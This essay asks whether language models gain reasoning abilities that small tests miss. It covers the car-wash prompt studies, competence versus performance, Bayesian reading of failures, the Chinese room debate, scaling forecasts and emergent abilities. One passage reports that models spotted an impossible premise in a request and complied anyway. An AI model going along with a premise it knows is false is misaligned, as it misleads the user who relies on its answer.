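# Do Language Models Gain Reasoning Abilities That Small Tests Miss?

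## What it means for a language model to have or lack an ability

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have often failed a reasoning test and later passed it, sometimes because a developer built a larger model and sometimes because a researcher reworded the question or let the same model compute for longer. Researchers still disagree about which early failures were due to real limits in the models and which were due only to poor tests.

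A question about a car wash shows how this can happen. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

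Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put a version of the question, with the distance at 100 meters, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked plainly, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials. Jo then added ten lines of instructions that gave the model the role of an expert adviser and required it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, and it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. With the role but not the four steps, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials, and with the role and extra facts, including where the car stood, it did so in 6 of 20. In all 17 successes, the model had written a "task" line about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures the line was about getting the person there. This is a pilot study of one question and one model, but its first 20 trials gave no sign that the model would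 usually recommend driving when given different instructions.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a list of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. When *T* is near zero, the highest-scoring token is almost certain to come next. Software around the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Jo used a temperature of 0.7, so the same question could get different answers, and the result is a rate.

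The scores depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them, and developers set them by training the model. In the longest stage of training, the network predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. The average error is called the training loss. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and, in fields such as mathematics, on problems whose answers a program can check. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so they were the same in all of Jo's trials, whatever the instructions.

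The difference was the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A prompt can be a question alone or a question with instructions, background and solved examples. Many models also write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. These steps affect the answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, once the words "get your car to the car wash" appear in the text, everything the model writes afterward depends on them.

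### Four things that can be too small

The phrase "small test" covers several different shortages, and each calls for a different remedy.

A model may lack an ability because it is too small or its training was too short. Scale means the size of a model, its training data or its training computation, and fixing a shortage of scale requires a new model.

The elicitation may be too weak, as it was when Jo asked a bare question. Elicitation means whatever testers use to bring out what a model can do: prompts, examples, tools, further training and computation.

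A model may also fail because it had too few attempts or too little test-time computation, which is the computation spent on answering rather than on training. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) compares an immediate answer to mental arithmetic, and an answer after a chain of thought to arithmetic with pen and paper. Some recent models write "thinking" tokens before they answer, and capping the number of these tokens can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed, even though its parameters are unchanged. Even 20 attempts can be too few, since a model that answers correctly one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing all of them.

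Finally, the test problems may be too small. Unlike the earlier mistakes, this one usually makes a weak model look strong. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have memorized every sum, a possibility that a test on twenty-digit numbers rules out.

A new model often differs from earlier ones in several of these ways at once. It may be larger and also write longer chains of thought by default, so a better score alone is not enough to tell which change caused the improvement.

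### Missed abilities and gained abilities

A model may fail a test of an ability it has. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done so on the bare car-wash question. The four steps in Jo's instructions did not mention cars, distances or car washes, and they would have suited almost any practical question, so whatever connected the washing with the car's location was already in the model. The steps did help, though, and a model that needs them arguably lacks something, since an ability that appears only under special instructions is less useful than one that appears without them.

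The other possibility is that the model lacks the ability and a larger or better-trained model has it. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that seven models with public parameters gave to "walk" and "drive". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with roughly 20 billion parameters, gave "walk" the higher probability on all six wordings of the car-wash question. GPT-OSS-120B, about six times as large, gave "drive" the higher probability on all six. The comparison did not settle whether a different prompt would have helped the smaller model. If no prompt would have, a tester who reported that GPT-OSS-20B lacked the ability would have been right, even after GPT-OSS-120B arrived, but would have been wrong to add that language models in general lack it.

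If a test misses an ability that a model has, the conclusion that the model lacks it is false. If the model does lack the ability and another model of its kind gains it, the conclusion is still true of the first model and is wrong only as a generalization to others. Better testing of the same model can reveal a missed ability, but finding a gained one requires building or obtaining another model.

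A single failure does not always show whether a model lacks an ability. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the four steps inside the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, and the model's score fell to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Someone who compared only the older model under the short prompt with the newer one under the long prompt would have concluded that the newer model had lost the ability. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics" that push the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then explained, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash.

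### Performance and competence

The usual terms for what a test shows and what lies behind it, performance and competence, come from linguistics. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". People make false starts, lose track of long sentences and change plans halfway through. Chomsky treated such slips, along with memory limits and distraction, as irrelevant to grammar, and described an ideal speaker free of them. Competence is then only one of several causes of what a person says, and the linguist has to infer it from imperfect evidence.

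The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that research comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction between competence and performance. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which both sides face equivalent constraints on showing what they know.

Whether a language model "knows" anything is disputed, and Millière and Rathkopf offer definitions that avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when nothing outside the ability of interest, such as an extra demand made by the test, interferes with it. Performance does not always reflect competence, since a student can perform well by cheating or badly because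 of panic. Lucky success, such as when the right answers happen to be very common tokens, does not count as competence.

Whether a model lacks an ability depends largely on which ability is meant. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that resemble the car-wash question. Each hides an impossible premise among numbers, such as someone carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. In other cases, a model identified the problem but complied anyway. The researchers repeated these cases with four models, either pointing out the trap or asking only about the underlying fact, and the models got more than 90% right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

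That holds for one competence, knowing that water runs through a slotted spoon. The models may still lack the competence to check such facts unprompted while planning, which the original requests required. The retest also covered only cases where the model had already noticed the trap. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no sign of noticing it in 31.1% of all requests, and those cases could include real gaps in competence.

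### What it would take to have a capability

A capability is what a model would reliably do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose more exactly that, roughly speaking, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". In full, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the temperature and the software around the model) under which, across questions about X, the model's output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

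A program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer any question correctly, but not reliably, so it doesn't count as having the ability. Failure under one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because the definition requires success only under "some set of background conditions", and another prompt might work better.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, without assuming that it has wishes or intentions. Its output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt also orders the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct but no longer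 depends on the numbers, so it is not evidence that the model is adding.

The same idea explains some failures. A model that declines to write hate speech because its developers trained it to may still be able to write it. Sonnet 4.5's advice to walk could be a similar case. Jo judged that about 70% of the failures treated the question as one about distance, which suggests that the output was aimed at minimizing effort rather than getting the car clean.

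This view risks making it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because any failure could count as a failure to try. Harding and Sharadin propose deciding in advance what counts as trying and considering how many outputs that test discards. If a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions, its results give little support for a broad claim about its abilities.

They also identify the model with its parameters and architecture, so a new prompt leaves the model the same, but further training produces a different one. By this definition, an ability that appears after further training strictly counts as gained. But they allow that if very little training is enough to produce the ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. The distinction between abilities that tests missed and abilities the model gained is therefore partly a matter of degree.

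### Three senses of "reasoning"

Disputes over whether a model can reason are often disputes about what "reason" means. In the least demanding sense, a model reasons if it reaches correct conclusions on new problems. The problems must be new because the training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Accuracy on new problems is evidence of reasoning in this sense, however the model arrived at its answers.

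In a stricter sense, a model has an ability only if it applies a rule regardless of the problem's wording or size, and does not apply the rule where it is irrelevant. Li and colleagues point out that a model that always favors driving would also answer the car-wash question correctly. They therefore ask a second question in which the reason for driving is gone, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. They built 100 such pairs and measured how often a model chose the option that satisfies the hidden requirement, both when the requirement applied and when it did not. The score is the first rate minus the second, so a model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it also acted on the requirement in 18% of trials where there was none, for a score of 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87, although this figure is somewhat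 inflated because their own judgments helped select the questions.

GPT-OSS-120B shows that a model can answer correctly even when the relevant rule only weakly influences its answer. Li and colleagues tested whether models would choose to walk or drive to a car wash at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. GPT-OSS-120B's preference for driving grew with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. It should have been equally strong at every distance if the need to bring the car had determined the answer. That need shifted all seven models toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The shift was enough for GPT-OSS-120B to answer correctly because its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away.

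In the most demanding sense, a model reasons only if the steps inside the network correspond to an inference. Answers alone cannot establish this, and a written chain of thought is not a direct record of the internal computation. The internal steps need not resemble human ones. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method for addition is competent at addition even if people add differently. Such a method is different from a store of memorized sums, but a network can contain both. They describe small networks in which researchers found memorized answers interfering with a general procedure the network had already formed.

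## Arguments about what a failed test can show

A failed test should usually make a tester less confident that a model has an ability, though it rarely settles the question. How much less confident depends on two probabilities. The first, test sensitivity (*s*), is the probability that a model with the ability passes this test under these conditions. The second, *g*, is the probability that a model without the ability passes anyway, perhaps by guessing or because the answer was in its training data.

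### How much a failure should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, combines these two numbers with what the tester believed beforehand. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it lacks it. After a failure,

new odds = prior odds × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *g*).

The fraction is the failure rate among models that have the ability divided by the failure rate among models that lack it. After a pass, the tester multiplies the prior odds by *s*/*g* instead.

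Suppose *g* is 0.05 and a tester starts with even odds, a 50% probability that the model has the ability. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, if the test is sensitive (*s* = 0.9), and by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, if it is insensitive (*s* = 0.1).

| Test sensitivity | Probability of the ability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 94.7% |
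| 0.1 | 48.6% | 66.7% |

A wrong answer is a good reason to doubt that a model has an ability if the test is sensitive, meaning that models with the ability usually pass it, but almost no reason if the test is insensitive. Jo's bare car-wash question seems to be insensitive. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the ability all along, the question's sensitivity for that model was close to zero.

Even an insensitive test gives some evidence, though. A pass raises the probability only if *s* is greater than *g*. In that case 1 − *s* is smaller than 1 − *g*, so a failure must lower it. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a pass as evidence that a model reasons but a failure on the same test as no evidence at all. The table shows how the two results balance. With *s* = 0.1, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 66.7%, and a failure lowers it to 48.6%. The tester should expect a pass 7.5% of the time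 and a failure 92.5% of the time, and the average weighted by those chances is the original 50%.

Small amounts of evidence can also add up. If a model failed 42 different tests, each as insensitive as the one in the table, the probability would fall to about 9.4%, roughly the same as after a single failure on the sensitive test. This works only if the failures are independent, so that whatever caused one did not also cause the others. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post about early tests of OpenAI's GPT-3, pointed out that testers can easily break this condition. At a temperature of zero, the model can repeat the same wrong answer forever, even when drawing several answers at a higher temperature and keeping the top-ranked one would almost always give the right answer. Because such repeats are not independent, 42 of them count as one failure. Varied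 attempts are more informative and can put a limit on how often the model succeeds, but only with the prompt used.

### Presence and absence

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It could attempt many tasks from a written description or a few examples, and early users found that small changes to a prompt could turn nonsense into a good answer. On July 17, 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded them, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that "the failure was mine" in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed", because a prompt and settings that worked had eventually turned up.

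This is right as a statement about proof. A pass proves that a model has an ability only if *g* is zero, and a failure proves that the model lacks it only if *s* is one. Testers can often bring *g* close to zero by asking for something hard to produce by luck, such as the sum of two twenty-digit numbers. Bringing *s* close to one is much harder, because the tester would have to rule out everything that might make a capable model fail. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) compared this to an ordinary mathematics exam. It is easy to imagine a student who knows the material but fails because of some upheaval at home, while a student who doesn't know it would need an "astronomically unlikely coincidence" to get everything right.

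The asymmetry is weaker when the test offers few options. A model that picks between "walk" and "drive" at random has a *g* of 0.5, so one correct answer to the car-wash question can at most double the odds that a model has the ability being tested.

The slogan is wrong if it means that failures are not evidence that a model lacks an ability. Another GPT-3 user came close to this reading in *GPT-3*, a blog post on writing story openings with the model, which states that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". A failure does prove only that, but it also makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability, because prompts fail more often when the model lacks it than when it has it.

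Gwern's own experience gives a reason to take some failures seriously. If a patient search nearly always finds a working prompt for an ability the model has, then the search as a whole is a sensitive test, even though each prompt in it is not. Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of the abilities the model has and 5% of those it lacks. A tester who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of having an ability would then lower that estimate to 9.5% after a failed search. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and Gwern chose the tasks on which the searches succeeded, so a search on very different tasks might be less sensitive.

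A longer search can also make a pass less convincing, because the person searching may put the answer into the prompt. One reader of nostalgebraist's post gave the extreme example of a prompt that gets GPT-3 to prove that P is not equal to NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Someone might find such a prompt with enough effort, but the result would be worthless if the prompt already contained the proof. Searching therefore tends to raise *g* along with *s*.

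Nostalgebraist preferred to train a model briefly on the task, which he compared to putting food at the end of a maze so that a mouse has a reason to show it knows the way. GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text would continue, and the writers of those texts often made mistakes, so a prompt that reads like the work of a confused person may well produce a confused continuation. Training on the task makes clear what the tester wants. It might also create the ability, which would raise *g*, but nostalgebraist thought this was unlikely to matter much, because adjusting a small subset of the parameters gave the same benefits as adjusting them all. Another commenter objected that training can also fail to bring out an ability that is there. Nostalgebraist agreed that it gives only a lower bound on ability, but replied that it at least pushes the model to use whatever would help it.

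The way a model fails also affects what the failure shows. GPT-3 scored low when OpenAI tested its translation from French without giving it any examples. The researcher janus, whose experiments nostalgebraist describes, found that in many of the failures the model had produced a blank line or another French phrase instead of a translation. For a response like this, a tester should replace the fraction in the formula with the probability of that exact response from a model that can translate, divided by its probability from one that can't. A model that hasn't identified the task may leave a blank line whether or not it can translate French, so the ratio is near one. A fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning would be stronger evidence that the model can't translate.

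### The Chinese room and the luminous room

In January 1990, *Scientific American* published both sides of a debate between the philosopher John Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. In their answer to Searle, the Churchlands described an observation with no sensitivity.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in symbols, and he chooses which symbols to pass back by following the rules, which identify symbols only by shape. The rules are so good that his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacks. His argument has three premises. The first is that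 programs are formal, which means that they operate on the shapes of symbols. The second is that minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things, such as an election. The third is that manipulating symbols is not by itself enough to give them meaning. He concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The Chinese room passes every test of behavior, unlike a language model that fails a reasoning question. The room seems to lack understanding, and the evidence is that someone looking inside finds none.

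Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that the premise about symbols and meaning assumes nearly everything Searle wanted to prove. To show that the story of the room could not support that premise, they imagined an opponent making a matching argument against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The opponent reasons that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not enough for luminance. As support, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black. The opponent concludes that electromagnetic waves cannot be light.

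Maxwell could answer that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The opponent would reply that frequency is irrelevant, because by Maxwell's own theory the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could then insist that the room is full of luminance, but that it is too feeble and its wavelength far too long for human eyes to see. The Churchlands wrote that he would be correct, but that people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

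They thought Maxwell could fairly insist that the premise that forces are not enough for luminance is false and assumes what is in dispute. He could also insist that the dark room shows nothing of interest about the nature of light, and that only continued research could settle the matter, by checking whether electromagnetic waves behave like light under the right conditions.

In the formula, a human eye in that room has a sensitivity of zero. The room would look dark whether Maxwell was right or wrong, so seeing darkness leaves the odds unchanged. The Churchlands held that finding no understanding inside the Chinese room is just as uninformative about whether symbol manipulation could ever produce meaning.

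Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They also doubted that conventional rule-following programs would ever think, because such programs had done poorly at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognizing objects. They were willing to count failures against a kind of machine, provided that the failures came from attempts at real tasks and not from a thought experiment.

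The dispute also involved size. The Churchlands placed their hopes in networks of simple units working in parallel, distant ancestors of today's language models. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who each play the part of one or more units in such a network, none of whom speaks Chinese. The Churchlands pointed out that a reasonable copy of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the combined population of 10,000 Earths. They also pointed out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They would expect the whole system to think if anyone assembled it.

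Searle rejected the comparison with light. Physicists explain light causally, and research can uncover the physical effects of electromagnetic waves. Symbols, as symbols, have no effects beyond triggering the next step of the program, and everyone already knows what 0s and 1s are. He added that the man in the room could read the same symbols as chess moves, and an onlooker could read them as stock-market predictions, so nothing in the symbols makes them about one subject rather than another. If the Churchlands meant the program as something abstract, it has no physical powers and is unlike a magnet. If they meant the physical machine that runs it, the comparison holds, but they have given up the claim Searle was attacking, that the program alone is enough. A bigger gym would not help, because one person working step by step can carry out any computation that the gym can.

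Some philosophers think the dilemma is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Chalmers's parody of it, which argues that a recipe is only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This argument fails because someone follows the recipe with real flour, and a running program is likewise a physical process with effects. This doesn't show that running a program produces understanding, but the Churchlands needed to show only that Searle's story leaves the question open.

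Searle's argument concerns understanding, not correct answers, and he granted from the start that the room answers perfectly. Even if he was right, his argument gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at reasoning in the least demanding sense, which requires only correct conclusions on new problems. But the Churchlands warned that a small or slow version of a process may show no trace of what the full version does, and that warning does apply to language models.

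### Where the comparison with light stops

The luminous room is persuasive partly because readers know that light did turn out to be electromagnetic waves. Maxwell's theory connected the moving magnet to light, and his equations gave the speed of the waves. Dividing that speed by the wavelength of visible light gives a frequency of several hundred trillion cycles per second. A physicist could therefore work out how much faster the magnet would have to move, and that it should then produce visible light.

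No comparable theory gives the scale at which reasoning should appear in a language model. Philosophers disagree even about which quantity matters in the Chinese room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker thinks the room misleads people because it slows thought down until they no longer recognize it, just as waving the magnet by hand produces waves whose frequency is too low to see as light. Daniel Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence itself. Tim Maudlin argued instead that a system could be extremely slow and still think.

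Researchers do have formulas that predict the training loss. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern used one to estimate the loss of models larger than GPT-3. The predicted loss is 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is the computation used in training, measured in days of work by a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73, and a thousand times as much computation gives about 1.24. Gwern then asked what abilities a model with the lower loss would have, and answered "I don't know", adding that apparently nobody else did either. As far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear. A more recent essay, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports the same complaint from the researcher Sara Hooker, who says such formulas reliably predict only the loss, while results on actual tasks are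 "murky or inconsistent".

An example from Gwern shows why the loss is a poor guide to abilities. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss. Spread over more than 70 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. A mistake that any reader would notice therefore hardly changes the average, and a contradiction between two distant sentences, such as a character who dies and later speaks, changes it even less. This means a small drop in the loss may or may not reflect a gain in an important ability.

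Without a theory like Maxwell's, the luminous room thought experiment shows only that a failure at small scale might be uninformative, not whether a particular failure is.

### When more scale becomes an excuse

A serious objection to the claim that language models will eventually reason is that no number of failed tests can refute it. The claim sets no upper limit on size, so someone who believes it can answer any failure by saying that the model was too small. A single success would refute the opposite claim, that no model of this kind will ever reason.

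People have made such appeals before. Churchland and Churchland recount that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1972 book, pointed to a pattern of failures in artificial intelligence and blamed a lack of background knowledge and common sense. Researchers dismissed his criticism. The Churchlands sum up their attitude to the failures: "Bigger machines and better programs should repair them in due course". By the late 1970s and early 1980s, increases in speed and memory were bringing diminishing improvements, and some researchers began to share Dreyfus's worries.

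The Churchlands blamed the failures of AI research on the design of the programs, while Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed the hardware. According to Gwern, Moravec observed in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years, and forecast that computers powerful enough to rival a person would become affordable in the 2020s. Both explanations fit the same disappointing decades, so the failures alone were not enough to decide between them.

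Nostalgebraist made the most careful version of the objection. He wrote his post in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He used large models constantly and was not hostile to them. He broke the enthusiasts' case into four claims: the loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data; it may fall until only the true randomness of text is left; a model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities; and those abilities will arrive fast enough to matter.

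He accepted everything except the last claim. The forecast matters if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one tenfold increase in scale, but nobody will ever see the gain if it takes 100 of them in succession. The abilities that people care about might also depend on the last small reductions in loss, where differences between models are too small to measure. He thought the usual evidence for rapid progress, that GPT-3 seemed smarter than its predecessor GPT-2, was weak. A larger model is better at guessing the task from a prompt, so its higher score may come partly from the test detecting its abilities more reliably rather than from a new ability.

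Nostalgebraist illustrated the problem with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's own report, GPT-3 with a handful of examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large did after training on the task. Either the prompts had badly understated GPT-3's abilities, or the extra size had added very little. An enthusiast could choose the first explanation and a skeptic the second, and he thought that no amount of prompting would decide between them. He later corrected himself, because a March 2021 paper had already described a way of optimizing prompts by training that brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size. A better test could therefore help answer the question, although he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

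### What makes an appeal to scale testable

Someone can reasonably argue that an ability will appear with more scale if they accept that failed tests make this less likely. Suppose they think the ability is equally likely to appear with the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tenfold increase in scale, or never, so each possibility has a probability of one sixth. Developers make three tenfold increases, and a perfectly sensitive test finds nothing. The three remaining possibilities now have a probability of one third each, so the probability of "never" has doubled. If the person responds by adding a sixth and a seventh increase to the list, they are explaining away the failures instead of counting them as evidence against the forecast.

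A failed test can count against a forecast only if the forecaster named the test and the scale in advance. Gwern's 2020 essay did this loosely. Judging by eye from graphs of GPT-3's results, Gwern expected many benchmarks to "fall" by 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times GPT-3's size, and named WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about what a word in a sentence refers to. If a model of that size, built and trained along the same lines, had still done badly, Gwern would have been wrong. But Gwern didn't give a score that would count as a "fall", and guessing already earns 50% on WinoGrande. Gwern also asked critics to name the specific task and number that would change their minds.

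The forecast also rested on a trend, which can give evidence before anyone reaches the stated scale. Janus, replying to nostalgebraist, showed how a test that records only success or failure might hide a trend. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% about 90%. If researchers counted only finished tasks, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, but measuring single steps could reveal the improvement earlier and let them estimate the scale at which the task would become possible. Real mistakes are not so uniform, and janus called the calculation a simplification. Still, it gives a way to measure how far a model is from succeeding at one task, roughly as Maxwell's theory did for the magnet. A flat trend would count against the appeal,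 as diminishing returns did in the years after Dreyfus's book.

Skeptics' forecasts also need to be checked against evidence. Nostalgebraist predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later models reason far better than he predicted, although they differ from GPT-3 in more than size. He also wrote that it was very hard to find a point where scale suddenly "flips a switch", and that GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception he knew. This claim was specific enough to test, and relevant evidence appeared within months. By November 2021 he had added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests. The results included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly with scale and two on which it jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

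The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. As a description of the models of the time, the claim fairly challenged anyone who had promised AGI by then. How strong it is as evidence about larger models depends on whether believers in scaling had expected AGI at the scale developers had reached, and on what test would have counted as showing AGI.

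An earlier exchange shows that a bet cannot test a disagreement if both sides expect the same result. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a forecast that a slightly better language model would fix most of the silly mistakes made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One reader had objected that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, which was "the very heart of the issue". Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* and offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to find failures too.

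Both men gave the result nearly the same probability, so it was almost no evidence for one view over the other. People who are free to search for new mistakes will find some in almost any model, whether or not it has improved. A fixed list of questions that GPT-3 had failed, with an agreed pass mark for GPT-4, would have been a better test.

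## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Researchers can test whether an ability appears as models grow by giving the same questions, with the same prompt, to several models that differ mainly in size and plotting the scores. Developers often build such a series, with the same design and training data but different numbers of parameters. If the small models fail and the large ones pass, the scores alone do not show whether the small models lacked the ability or the test missed it.

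The horizontal axis can be the number of parameters, the training computation or the training loss. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per parameter per token of text. Many developers trained every model in a series on the same amount of text, so parameters and computation rose together. But DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher and took about as much computation to train, because DeepMind used far more text. The two models are therefore close together on an axis of computation, despite their difference in size. On an axis of training loss, a small model trained for a long time appears next to a large model trained briefly if the two predict text equally well.

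### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of graphs with an unusual shape, in which scores stayed near the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Much of their evidence came from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

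One graph shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, when their scores jumped. LaMDA models' scores jumped at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. The task was the same for both, so the size at which an ability appears cannot depend on the task alone.

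The Word in Context test provides a better example of a failure that misled people. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing earns 50%. With one solved example in the prompt, neither the largest GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processes text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that uses the words on both sides. Google's PaLM also processes text from left to right, but its score rose well above chance between the version with 62 billion parameters and the one with 540 billion, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, but a larger model of the same general kind was enough to beat chance.

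Some methods of bringing out an ability also worked only in large models. Wei and colleagues report that asking for a chain of thought did not beat asking for the answer directly until models reached about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. A tester who saw no benefit from this prompt in a small model would have been wrong to conclude that it couldn't help larger ones.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

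Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability *p* raised to the power *L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which changes in a straight line with *p*. For an answer of ten tokens:

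| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When only perfect answers count, the score barely rises as *p* increases from 0.5 to 0.8, then rises by 49 points as *p* increases from 0.8 to 0.95. This is the arithmetic janus used for a task of 100 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

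"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. The researchers had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores for the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

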